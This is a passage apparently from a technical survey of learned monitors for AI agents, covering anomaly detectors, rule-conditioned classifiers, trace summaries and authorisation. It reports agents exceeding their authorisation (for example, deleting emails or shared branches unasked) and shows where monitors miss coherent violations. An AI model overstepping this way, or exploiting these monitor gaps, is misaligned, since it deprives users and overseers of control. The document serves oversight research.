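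Training minimises the sum of two penalties, with the second counted at half weight. The first applies unless a task's numbers are closer, by a set margin, to those of its own trace than to those of other tasks' traces. This teaches the model which steps suit which task. The second is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed steps, which teaches the model the usual order and combination of steps. At run time, a trace should look anomalous if it lies far from its task or is poorly reconstructed. Advani does not give the formula for the final score, though it presumably combines these two measures.

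The training set consisted of 5,752 good traces from two public collections. One has plain-language steps from fields such as banking and telecoms, and the other has structured tool calls. To make anomalies for testing, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into good traces. In one example, an agent that should be changing a customer's phone contracts also searches for new applications to download.

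The table shows results on these artificial anomalies. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are anomalous, recall is the share of anomalies flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5, prompted to judge the trace | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted in the same way | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
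| Variational autoencoder, a standard anomaly detector | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The standard detector received only the average of all the steps, which mostly hides a single odd step. Trajectory Guard did about as well as the two language models and took 32 milliseconds per trace, while they took 600 to 735. The language models were small ones from 2024, though, and current models would probably be more accurate. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 5% of the good traces.

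Advani also tested it on two collections of failures that other researchers had assembled. It flagged 86% of 3,802 traces from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 logs from multi-agent systems. Neither collection contains any normal traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Without a false-positive rate, these results can't support a claim about real use.

The bigger problem for the shop is that Trajectory Guard is designed to detect incoherence, and an unapproved refund is a coherent way to help a customer with a broken lamp. The refund is a violation because the approval step is missing, whereas GPT-5 was told to create anomalies by adding steps unrelated to the task. The detector also depends partly on labelled examples, because Advani set its threshold using anomalies that GPT-5 had made in the same way as those in the test.

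The model also does worse on long traces. F1 was 0.96 for traces of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with more than ten. This is because 128 numbers cannot hold all the detail of a long trace, so the model reconstructs long but valid traces poorly and raises false alarms.

In the slightly later *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to locate the step at which a run went wrong, so that the agent can return to that point and try again. For this they built a data set by disturbing traces and then completing them. They found that a generally capable model is not automatically good at supervising an agent's steps. Locating the fault would really help whoever reviews the alarm, since a score for a 30-step run doesn't show where to look.

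### From unusual to forbidden

All these monitors are based on the assumption that a run unlike the training traces is probably a violation. This holds only if the training traces are compliant, compliant runs resemble one another, and violations look different from compliant runs.

Forrest and colleagues plausibly expected attacks to look different from normal behaviour, because an intruder who exploits a flaw usually makes the program do something its programmers never intended, such as start a new process. But they expected to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password. Most of an agent's violations are more like the password case, because the agent uses its normal tools in a normal way and lacks only the authority to do so.

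Sommer and Paxson (2010) raised broader objections in *Outside the Closed World*, which asked why hardly anyone used anomaly detectors on working networks despite years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding new things. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from ordinary examples, so its designers have to assume that those examples cover everything acceptable. Normal network traffic is too varied for that assumption to hold, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time. They also described a "semantic gap" between reporting that something is unusual and telling the operator whether it matters under the organisation's own policy.

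The semantic gap is just as wide for agents, but how much their behaviour varies depends more on the agent. An agent using the shop's four tools produces fairly regular traces, while a coding agent with a shell may run a different set of commands every time. Even a narrow agent behaves less regularly than sendmail. Mohammadi's check for a fixed order of steps worked on scripted runs but raised many flags once a language model ran the desk.

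Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to narrow the task and be clear about which attacks they want to find, rather than rejecting the approach outright. The shop could follow this advice by using a learned baseline to choose 20 runs a week for an employee to read. That might turn up problems no rule covers, such as the agent's first use of a new store-credit tool. Using the same baseline to block refunds would be a mistake, particularly because even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false when violations are rare.

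### Violations in the training traces

The project page for the mined automata, *Specification Mining*, adopts the maxim "Common behavior is correct behavior." This is a reasonable assumption about software that people have tested and used for years, though it failed even there when several of the X11 programs violated the rule. The assumption is much weaker for agents because, as Cao and colleagues found, a good result often hides a broken procedure. A team that trains its monitor on successful runs may therefore teach it that skipping a step is normal.

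If violations are rare, removing uncommon behaviour from the learned model should get rid of most of them. But it also removes legitimate behaviour that is rare. Suppose that 3% of the shop's large refunds lack an approval, and in another 2% the manager first refuses and then approves after seeing a photograph. A cutoff of 5% removes both patterns, so the monitor will flag both. If the agent skips approval in a fifth of large refunds, the cutoff will leave that violation in the model.

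The shop can clean the training set by running its existing formal rules over the old traces and discarding any that break them. That works for Rule 1, but Rule 1 doesn't need a learned monitor if the shop can already check it formally. For everything else, someone has to read traces, as the expert did in the X11 experiment.

Contamination is more dangerous when the monitor keeps learning during use, because a violation that succeeds can teach the monitor that the action is allowed. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) studies this problem in web applications. Some applications fail to check whether a logged-in user may see a particular record, so a user can change the order number in a request and read a stranger's order. The monitor sits outside the application and has to learn from the traffic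 who may do what. If it treats every successful response as proof of permission, a successful intrusion will make later ones look normal.

Their monitor therefore requires evidence from independent sources before it accepts a permission, and it quarantines suspicious evidence. It can also undo what it learned from evidence that later proves bad, and it lets old permissions expire. It judges each request only on evidence from before the request arrived, so a request cannot be used as evidence that it is allowed.

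In a simulation with 64,400 requests, this monitor caught every violation and learned no false permissions. Removing either the quarantine or the requirement for independent sources raised the contamination rate to 100%. But the full version also flagged 33.65% of the legitimate requests, and its F1 of 56.63% implies that only about two in five flags were correct. Its strict conditions for learning permissions keep it from learning many real ones. Lin and colleagues used only synthetic traffic, so this trade-off could be better or worse in a real application.

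### When the agent's habits change

Forrest and colleagues kept a separate store for each program, software version and configuration, and did not allow for normal behaviour to change. This is manageable for sendmail, which changes when an administrator installs a new version, but the shop's agent may change whenever the provider updates the model or someone edits the prompt. If the new model always asks the manager before it looks up the order, the monitor will flag every large refund even though no rule has been broken, while the automaton for Rule 1 would be unaffected.

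The shop can retrain the monitor for each new model. It needs traces from the model before the model serves real customers, and it can collect them by replaying old requests with test copies of its tools, much as Forrest and colleagues used artificial messages. But if the new model skips approval for one in ten large refunds, a monitor retrained on its traces will learn to treat that as normal. Continuous retraining has the same weakness, and people are even less likely to notice the problem. It also helps the kind of attacker Ko described, who changes habits gradually.

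A better approach is to keep the old baseline for a while and have a person review new patterns before the monitor accepts them. Suppose the new model causes 400 alarms in its first week, all because it asks the manager before the lookup. In a store of pairs or a mined automaton, those alarms correspond to one or two new transitions, which someone who knows the policy can approve in a few minutes. A detector like Trajectory Guard would give the reviewer 400 scores, and they would have to work out from the traces what the runs had in common.

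## Learning to detect violations of a stated rule

An anomaly score can't show whether the agent broke a particular rule, because the detector never receives the rules. Another kind of learned monitor takes the trace and a rule in ordinary language, which nobody has to formalise first, and determines whether the trace violates the rule. For the trace with orders 7301 and 7302, it should output "violation" when given Rule 1 and "no violation" when given Rule 2.

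An organisation can prompt a general language model to do this, as Mohammadi did for his refund desk. It can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples of this task. Each example consists of a rule r, a trace x and the correct verdict y, and training reduces the average penalty, −log P(y | r, x). The penalty is close to zero when the model gives the correct verdict a probability near 1, and about 4.6 when that probability is 1%. Fine-tuning can make a small, fast model good at the task, but it takes thousands of labelled examples, and the model also learns any mistakes the labels repeat.

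### PolicyGuardBench

Wen and colleagues built a large set of such examples, PolicyGuardBench, and used it to train a monitor called PolicyGuard-4B. They started from 733 runs of a web agent on five simulated websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a map and a site for software projects. They converted each run into short lines of text, such as "Step 1: Click link 'My Account'". The runs averaged 9.3 steps.

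GPT-4o then read each trace with its outcome and proposed two or three rules for it. One rule forbids clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. After removing duplicates and rules that nobody could check, the researchers had 2,195 rules. They matched these with traces from the same website, which gave over 314,000 rule-trace pairs, and selected 59,997 of them.

The researchers first labelled a sample of the pairs by hand and settled their guidelines. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B then imitated their labelling on the rest and gave a confidence for each label. People reviewed the cases with low confidence or inconsistent answers. As a final check, people independently relabelled 287 pairs and agreed with the existing label on 89.8% of them.

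The researchers split the pairs about 80 to 20 into training and test sets, keeping all pairs from the same trace in the same set. They report 49,997 training pairs and 12,000 test pairs, which add up to 61,997, or 2,000 more than the total number of pairs. A training set of 47,997 would fit both the total and the 80:20 split, so 49,997 is probably a misprint.

PolicyGuard-4B is the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned to answer "violation" or "no violation". The table compares it with models prompted to do the same task.

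| Monitor | Accuracy | F1 | Milliseconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 0.88 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning | 69.0% | 0.53 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 0.88 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 0.89 | 305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 0.87 | 1,238 |
| Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier | 57.5% | 0.00 | 40 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 42.5% | 0.60 | 165 |

Fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy by 21 percentage points, to the level of models many times its size. The large models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones might do better, although errors in the labels would make an improvement hard to measure.

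The safety classifiers Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 scored like monitors that ignore their input. Violations make up 42.4% of all the pairs, so a monitor that passes everything would be right in about 57.6% of cases with an F1 of 0, and one that flags everything would be right in 42.4% with an F1 of 0.60. Llama Guard 2 matches the first pattern and Llama Guard 3 the second. Wen and colleagues write that Llama Guard 3 often called clear violations safe, but its scores fit a model that flagged nearly every trace, and in either case it was not applying the rule.

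Of the 1,091 PolicyGuard-4B errors that Wen and colleagues analysed, 90.3% were missed violations. If the test set contains the same share of violations as the whole dataset, the monitor missed about one violation in five and flagged between 1 and 2% of compliant pairs. It did somewhat worse on traces with more than nine steps. In a sample of 100 errors, common causes were rules that forbid scrolling under certain conditions, confusion between clicking a text box and typing in it, and missing final confirmations.

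### How far the result carries

Wen and colleagues also trained the monitor on four websites and tested it on the fifth. Averaged over the five choices of test website, accuracy was 93.3% on the websites used in training and 90.8% on the new one. Each rule applies to only one website, so the monitor had not been trained on the new website's traces or its rules. This is better evidence of generalisation than the main test, where the researchers separated the traces but do not report separating the rules. However, the same agent produced the traces for all five websites, and the same model wrote the first draft of every rule.

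GPT-4o wrote each rule just after reading a trace, so its rules tend to mention the buttons and forms in that trace. A shop writes its policy before the runs, in terms such as "customer data" that match no button, and the monitor could be much less accurate on such rules. With the same error rates, precision would also be far lower where violations are rare. The 12,000 test pairs come from only about 150 different traces, so they cover less behaviour than 12,000 separate traces would.

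Wen and colleagues also cut the violating traces down to their first one to five steps and relabelled them. PolicyGuard-4B was right in 91.0% of cases with one step and 81.9% with five. Llama 3.2 3B, which found fewer than one in five violations in full traces, was right in 90.9% of cases with one step and 56.9% with five. A monitor that flags so few violations can only be right that often if nearly all the one-step traces are compliant. This explains the results more simply than the researchers' suggestion that the first step often reveals the agent's intention and later harmless steps obscure it. The high accuracy after one step is therefore weak evidence that a monitor can foresee violations.

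Finally, the researchers let PolicyGuard-4B block a web agent's actions during a run. It stopped 72% of the violating actions the agent proposed, and the agent could then try again. The share of tasks completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. These percentages would fit 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, and with so few tasks the gain could be due to chance. The checks added about 0.27 seconds over ten steps, while the agent needed 2.86 seconds per step.

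### Models that accept a new policy at run time

PolicyGuard-4B checks one rule at a time, but the shop has four rules and many companies have dozens. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained models that take a whole policy as input and detect whether a conversation breaks any part of it. They mention Air Canada, which a tribunal held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had wrongly offered, a kind of mistake that classifiers with fixed categories of harm don't cover.

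The DynaBench data set began with about 500 handwritten rules, which language models helped expand to 5,000. The researchers combined these into 40,000 policies and had models write conversations for them. GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. If it found any rule broken, the whole conversation counted as a violation. DynaGuard has to predict the same label from the whole policy at once. The test set has 543 conversations, based on handwritten scenarios, and none of its rules occur in the training data.

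The researchers fine-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters on 40,000 DynaBench examples and 40,000 from older safety data sets. A third of the training examples included written reasoning before the verdict, so the finished models can either reason first or answer immediately. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the labels.

The largest DynaGuard model reached an F1 of 73.1% on the DynaBench test, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. Its score fell by less than one point when it answered without reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, scored 26.7% before training, 33.3% after training on safety data alone, and 75.4% after training on DynaBench. Like the safety classifiers' scores on PolicyGuardBench, this suggests that learning to recognise harm teaches a model little about applying other rules.

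OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two content moderation models with downloadable weights, trained to reason from a policy the user supplies and to label text under it. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an internal test in which a model receives several policies at once and is counted as right only if its labels under all of them are correct. The larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

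A model can score below 50% even if it judges most individual policies correctly. If each case had five policies and the model judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently, it would get all five right in only 47% of cases. The test covered text classification, so it doesn't show how well the model judges an agent's tool calls. TechInformed also reports, from OpenAI's own document, that classifiers trained on large labelled sets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the models may be too slow or expensive to run on everything.

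*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark that covers both families, shows how each receives its input. gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy in the developer's instructions and the conversation in the user's message. DynaGuard receives numbered rules and a transcript in separately marked parts of the prompt and answers PASS or FAIL. Keeping the rules separate from the trace is important because a trace can contain text from strangers. If an incoming email contains a claim that the shop has abolished Rule 3, the monitor should treat that claim as evidence, not as a change of policy.

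### DynaGuard on agent traces

DynaGuard learned from conversations, so its performance on tool calls needs a separate test, which Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide in *AdaGuard*. Their data set, AdaptiveSafety, contains policies of 1 to 100 rules and records of agents, though some examples contain only a user's request. They trained their own monitor, AdaGuard, to list every broken rule and tested it alongside DynaGuard and GPT-5.2. The error rates below are calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

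| Monitor | AdaptiveSafety: violations missed | AdaptiveSafety: compliant cases flagged | DynaBench: violations missed | DynaBench: compliant cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 27% | 45% | 31% | 9% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 6% | 42% | 25% | 9% |

DynaGuard's false-positive rate was five times as high on AdaptiveSafety as on its own benchmark, and its overall accuracy fell from 80.1% to 64.1%, where guessing would give 50%. AdaGuard also made many more false alarms on DynaGuard's benchmark, where DynaGuard was more accurate. Each trained monitor did better than the other on data from its own developers, so a company should test either one on the company's own traces and rules before using it.

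GPT-5.2, which has no reported training on either data set, flagged 42% of the compliant cases in AdaptiveSafety. It may flag agents too readily, or AdaGuard may also have learned conventions in training that someone reading only the policy could not know, such as whether a refused attempt counts as a violation. The scores alone can't settle this. People would need to relabel the cases on which GPT-5.2 and the labels disagree.

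AdaGuard was also better at naming the broken rules on its own benchmark, AdaptiveSafety. Its 8B version listed exactly the right set in 77.1% of cases, compared with 52.7% for GPT-5.2. This helps the shop because an employee who sees a flag for Rule 1 knows to look for an approval, but one who sees only FAIL has to check all four rules.

### Rule or suspicion

A monitor could score well on any of these benchmarks without applying the rule. If most violating traces contain something that looks wrong, such as an email to an outsider, the monitor can flag whatever looks suspicious and often be right. It would fail on the shop's Rule 1, because a refund to a customer with a broken lamp looks innocent.

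One way to test for this is to change the rule and keep the trace. *LPG* (2026) reports an experiment on cases that violated a policy. The researchers deleted only the broken rules, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in just 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-4B's result may overstate how well it responds to rule changes, because its F1 with the full policy was only 26.9%, and a model that rarely flags anything will call most cases safe with or without the deleted rules. When the researchers removed the whole policy, the models labelled almost every case safe, so DynaGuard does need some rules before it flags a case. But it often still flagged cases that broke none of the remaining rules.

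The order of the rules shouldn't affect the verdict either. In the same work, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% after the rules were shuffled, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%.

Nagarajan and colleagues used pairs of rules for the same purpose, such as their two spending limits for the same trace. Other pairs differ in which email domains they permit, or in whether they permit a particular operation. A monitor that ignores the rule gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets half of the verdicts right but never both in a pair. Random guessing would get both right in a quarter of the pairs.

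On 50 pairs with opposite correct verdicts, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model got both versions right in 60% of pairs when it read the full trace. The 31-billion-parameter model got 92%. The smaller model did especially poorly on the lists of domains, with only 9 of 24 pairs right. When it read a short summary of the trace instead, it got 88% of all pairs right, so a fairly small model can apply a changed rule if the relevant facts are easy to find. Nagarajan and colleagues also made 50 pairs in which the change of wording should not affect the verdict. On these, reading summaries gave correct verdicts on both versions in 74% of pairs, compared with 86% for reading full traces, so the model reading summaries also changed its verdict more often when it shouldn't have.

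Part of the problem was the original prompt, which asked for a suspicion score from 1 to 10, where the top scores meant a "clear covert violation". This wording encourages a model to judge whether the agent was hiding something. A revised prompt asked only how confident the model was that the agent had broken the stated rule. With the revised prompt, all the monitors ranked traces more accurately on rules that combine several facts, though the larger model did worse on one set of customer-service rules. Even so, the shop has little reason to ask a monitor about secrecy when it wants to know about approvals.

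A monitor's verdict and its score can also contradict each other. One rule forbade email to anyone the user had not mentioned. When the smaller model read full traces, it called 198 of the 207 compliant ones violations, yet it gave 160 of those 198 the lowest possible suspicion score. Someone using the scores instead of the verdicts could have dismissed most of these false alarms.

Feng and colleagues tried to prevent such failures through training. AdaGuard's training data include copies of a trace under altered policies, for instance with a different threshold or exception, and copies of a policy with altered traces. Other copies only reorder or rename the rules. This design is sensible because the same trace can be compliant under one policy and a violation under another, so a model can't label both examples correctly by looking only for suspicious behaviour. However, they did not train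 a version without these copies, so their results don't show how much the copies helped.

### Records written before the rule exists

The summaries that helped the smaller model came from Nagarajan and colleagues, who made them for checking old traces against new rules. They used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model in two roles. As the writer, it recorded what happened in each trace without judging the agent. Later, as the reader, it received the record and one new rule, but not the trace. Most results are for a narrative record, a chronological account of about 1,100 tokens that lists every action with its recipients, amounts and outcome.

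The tests used 900 traces, 300 from each of three benchmarks. SHADE-Arena has office tasks, and in half of its traces the agent also carried out a hidden harmful task. The τ-bench traces cover a shop and an airline, and the τ²-bench traces cover a telephone company's support desk. Some rules forbid a single action, and a second set restates these rules in plain words without naming any tools. Other rules combine facts, such as who received an email and which people the user mentioned.

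The study measures accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violating trace has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant one, with ties counting half. Suppose two violating traces score 8 and 4, and three compliant ones score 5, 2 and 1. The violating trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC measures only how well the scores rank the traces, so a monitor with a high AUC can still give poor verdicts if its threshold for flagging a trace is too high or too low.

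| Rules | Record, 12B reader | Full trace, 12B reader | Full trace, 31B reader | List extracted by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| SHADE-Arena, plain words | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| SHADE-Arena, combined facts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| τ-bench, plain words | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
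| τ-bench, combined facts | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| τ²-bench, single action | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| τ²-bench, plain words | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

When the same model read both, it did at least as well with the record as with the full trace on all eight sets, and the advantage was statistically reliable on four. Removing tool names from the rules made little difference when the model read records but often hurt its performance when it read full traces. Part of the record's advantage came from having the relevant facts already gathered. When the smaller model had to list the relevant actions in the full trace before giving its verdict, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the two formats. But the model had to repeat this step for every new SHADE-Arena rule, reading about 30,000 tokens each time, compared with about 2,100 for a record.

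Using a record takes more work than rereading the trace if the organisation checks only one rule, because the writer has to read the whole trace once. It takes less work starting with the second rule on SHADE-Arena and τ-bench, and the third on τ²-bench. The saving also depends on the rules arriving at different times. In a test with ten rules in a single prompt, reading the full trace took about as much work as using a record and was similarly accurate.

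For the last column of the table, a simple program lists every tool call in order, with any addresses, amounts, dates and identifiers it can find, and the smaller model reads the list. On the two customer-service benchmarks, the list had the highest AUC or tied for it on every set about single actions, and it took the least compute to read. It had an unfair advantage on τ-bench, because the text given to the other readers left out the tool calls in half the traces. τ²-bench has no such difference, and the list's lead over the record there is small but reliable. A shop that logs the arguments of every call can therefore check a rule such as "the agent must not cancel an order" without a model-written record. However, the list omits the customer's messages, and it was no better than guessing on τ-bench's combined rules. SHADE-Arena's logs contain no arguments, and the list did worse than the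 record on every set there.

The format of the record also affects whether it keeps the details needed to check a rule. Nagarajan and colleagues tried a form with seven fixed sections, and in one case the writer reduced ten purchases to a single line without the amounts, which are needed to check a spending limit. Across 611 actions, the narrative record kept the recipient, amount or file next to the action in 71% of cases, while the fixed form did so in only 30%. For the shop, the entry "the manager approved a refund" would be useless for checking Rule 1 without the order number.

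Records failed on three kinds of evidence:

- Long outputs. On 159 traces of agents using a computer, much of the evidence was in the contents of files and the output of commands. The AUC was 0.77 with the record and 0.90 with the full trace. Adding the agent's main actions with their results to a record recovered most of the loss but made it almost as long as the trace.
- The content of messages. On two rules that required a judgement about what an email said or what the user had asked for, the record's AUC was 0.127 lower.
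- The identity of whoever acted. On τ²-bench, customers use tools too. In 14 compliant traces, the record mentioned that someone had switched on roaming but not that it was the customer. The reader flagged 12 of them under a rule that forbids the agent to do so. It flagged none of the other 247 compliant traces.

Every later check misses anything the writer leaves out, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original traces. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the record.

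### What labels can teach

Labels limit both how well a monitor can learn a rule and how accurately a benchmark can measure its performance, so ambiguous rules cause problems in training and evaluation. Nagarajan and colleagues had to drop two of their rules for τ-bench after an audit. One forbade booking a flight with an airport the user had not named, and their labelling script counted JFK as unnamed when the user had said "New York". A sensible person could decide this either way, so a monitor that disagrees with the label hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

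Scripts can also be wrong about clear rules. The audit found that the script for a $100 spending limit had added up catalogue prices instead of the money charged or refunded. It also found that many traces used the same identifier for different tool calls, so the script had matched some calls to the wrong results. Correcting the second error raised the number of spending violations from 64 to 79. Because a script gives the same label every time, its mistakes are systematic, and a model trained on its labels would learn to repeat them.

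Errors in model-written labels are harder to find because no code shows how the model reached its answer. They are also more likely under long policies. If GPT-4o wrongly reported a violation in 1% of its checks of single rules, a compliant conversation under a policy of 50 rules would have a 39% chance of being mislabelled, assuming independent errors. To estimate the real error rate, Hoover and colleagues had people review 743 of the harder training examples. The reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (about 50% here), was 0.85. For the test set, people reviewed only 25 examples and agreed with 24 of the labels (96%).

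Label errors limit measured accuracy. If 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect monitor would disagree with those labels and score 90%. A monitor that is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the label errors, would score 86%, because it would match a correct label in 85.5% of cases and a wrong label in another 0.5%.

PolicyGuardBench appears to be at this ceiling. People who relabelled a sample of 287 pairs agreed with 89.8% of the labels, and PolicyGuard-4B, Gemma 3 12B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored within a point of 90%. It's unlikely that all four are almost perfect. They may read doubtful rules much as the model that wrote the labels did, and so make some of the same mistakes. Some of the disagreement with the labels could also be due to the people who relabelled the pairs, and with a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere between about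 86 and 93%. Given this much doubt about the labels, the small differences between the four models don't show which is best at applying rules.

Observing what happened, instead of inferring it from text, removes part of the problem. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) run the tool calls in a working environment and use the recorded outcomes to help decide whether a call broke the policy. Running a call can show whether a refund went through, though it can't settle whether a promise was unreasonable. One model generates requests meant to make the agent break the rules, and the researchers train a monitor on the verified results. Compared with an agent that only had the policy in its prompt, their final monitor reduced the success rate of attacks by 40 to 44% in relative terms and rejected fewer legitimate requests. People also reviewed the test sets, which covered 254 scenarios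 kept out of training.

Before the shop pays for thousands of labels for Rule 4, it should check how often its own staff agree. It could ask two employees to judge the same 200 replies separately. If they disagree on 40, a monitor trained on one employee's labels will learn that person's idea of "unreasonable", and testing it against those labels won't reveal the disagreement. The manager should review the 40 replies and amend the rule wherever the policy doesn't give an answer. The employees can then label new replies under the clearer rule, and the 40 disputed replies are a good test of whether the monitor applies it correctly.

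## Deciding whether an action was authorised

A verdict can be uncertain even when the rule is clear. A $140 refund on order 5512 complies with Rule 1 if the manager approved it and violates the rule if nobody did. The tool call is identical in both cases, so the monitor has to find out who, if anyone, approved the refund.

### The parts of an authorisation

An authorisation is permission for a particular action, given by someone entitled to give it. It has several parts, and a fault in any one of them makes the same $140 refund a violation:

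| Part | The refund is authorised | The refund is not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | The manager approves it through the approval tool | The customer writes that the manager approved it |
| Entitlement | The manager may approve refunds of up to $500 | A warehouse worker approves it |
| Action and target | The approval is for a refund on order 5512 | The approval is for a replacement lamp |
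| Duration | The approval is valid today, for one refund | The agent has already used the approval once |
| Withdrawal | The approval still stands | The manager withdrew it before the agent paid |

Nobody can authorise more than they are entitled to do themselves. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns people who let agents use their online accounts, allows users to delegate only the rights they already have. A manager with a $500 refund limit therefore can't authorise a $600 refund, even if her written instruction is clear.

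The monitor should judge an authorisation as it stood when the agent acted. A refund that the manager approved beforehand remains compliant even if she withdraws her approval an hour later. Rule 1 requires prior approval, so approving a refund an hour late doesn't make it compliant. Withdrawals are harder to track when several agents share a task. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that one agent may keep acting on consent that the user has already withdrawn from another.

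*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of a user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or extends the grant. The shop's policy is a standing grant for refunds of up to $100, and the manager's approval extends that grant for one order.

### Access, relevance and earlier approvals

An agent can have technical access to an action without being authorised to take it, and the two are easy to confuse. The shop's refund tool pays any amount the agent enters, but the policy forbids most large refunds. Permission for one step also doesn't imply permission for the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a document but not to send it to anyone.

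An action can also serve the user's goal even if the user hasn't authorised it. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. She loses nothing important and might have agreed to all of these changes, but she had asked only for suggestions.

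To measure how often agents exceed their authorisation, Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions go beyond it. The agents were technically able to take those actions. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of all runs and 19.1% of those that completed the task. More reasoning effort made no overall difference.

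On 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs when someone had planted malicious instructions, so they were not mainly responding to attacks. The 19.2% figure is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday work, because Zhang and colleagues modelled every task on a known failure. It also counts only the unauthorised actions that the researchers had listed in advance.

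Approval of an earlier action doesn't cover a later one just because the two are similar, but some software treats it as if it does. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines how coding agents store a user's approvals for reuse. After a user approves one `chmod` command, which changes who may read, write or run a file, a stored rule can match later `chmod` commands with different arguments. Users may also choose to give broader approval. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, lets them approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Only the second choice authorises the next command, and a monitor can't tell which one the user made unless the log records it.

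### Four hard cases

A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, stored on a developer's own machine, a shared server, or both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and tried to delete them. The request clearly authorised some deletion, but it did not specify which branches or where, and the user may have meant only the local ones. Since other people may depend on the shared branches and the deletion is hard to undo, the agent should have asked first. It would not have needed to ask if the user had just read a list of six old branches on the server and replied, "Yes, clean those up", and the agent had deleted only those six.

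**A refund approved for one order and issued on another.** In the violating trace, the manager approved a refund on order 7301, and the agent also issued one on order 7302. The second refund was unauthorised, even though she would very likely have approved it if asked. If she had answered the request for 7301 with "Fine, and do the other lamp too," she would have authorised both refunds. A monitor that compares order numbers would then raise a false alarm, because her reply doesn't include the number 7302.

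Suppose an agent opens an email containing the sentence "The manager has approved all refunds for this customer." Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models treats instructions inside emails, documents and tool results as information, not commands. The sentence therefore does not itself authorise any refunds, but it may accurately report an approval the manager gave elsewhere, and the agent can ask her.

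A monitor could guard against such text by ignoring all tool results, as Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code does. This would not work at the shop, where the manager's approval arrives as a tool result. That result is trustworthy because only a manager can write to the approval tool. The shop's monitor should accept approvals only from that tool, whatever the wording.

A general instruction does not lift a specific prohibition. For example, if a project's instructions forbid force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history, a user who writes "Do whatever it takes to get this released today" has not authorised a force-push. Anthropic's settings for Claude Code allow an exception only when the user describes the exact action, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" does not.

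Even a specific request may not authorise an action if the user isn't entitled to lift the prohibition. Anthropic's settings therefore separate soft blocks, which a specific request can override, from hard blocks, which it can't. An organisation has to choose between them carefully, because developers can also override its soft blocks with their own lists of exceptions.

### Same operation, different permission

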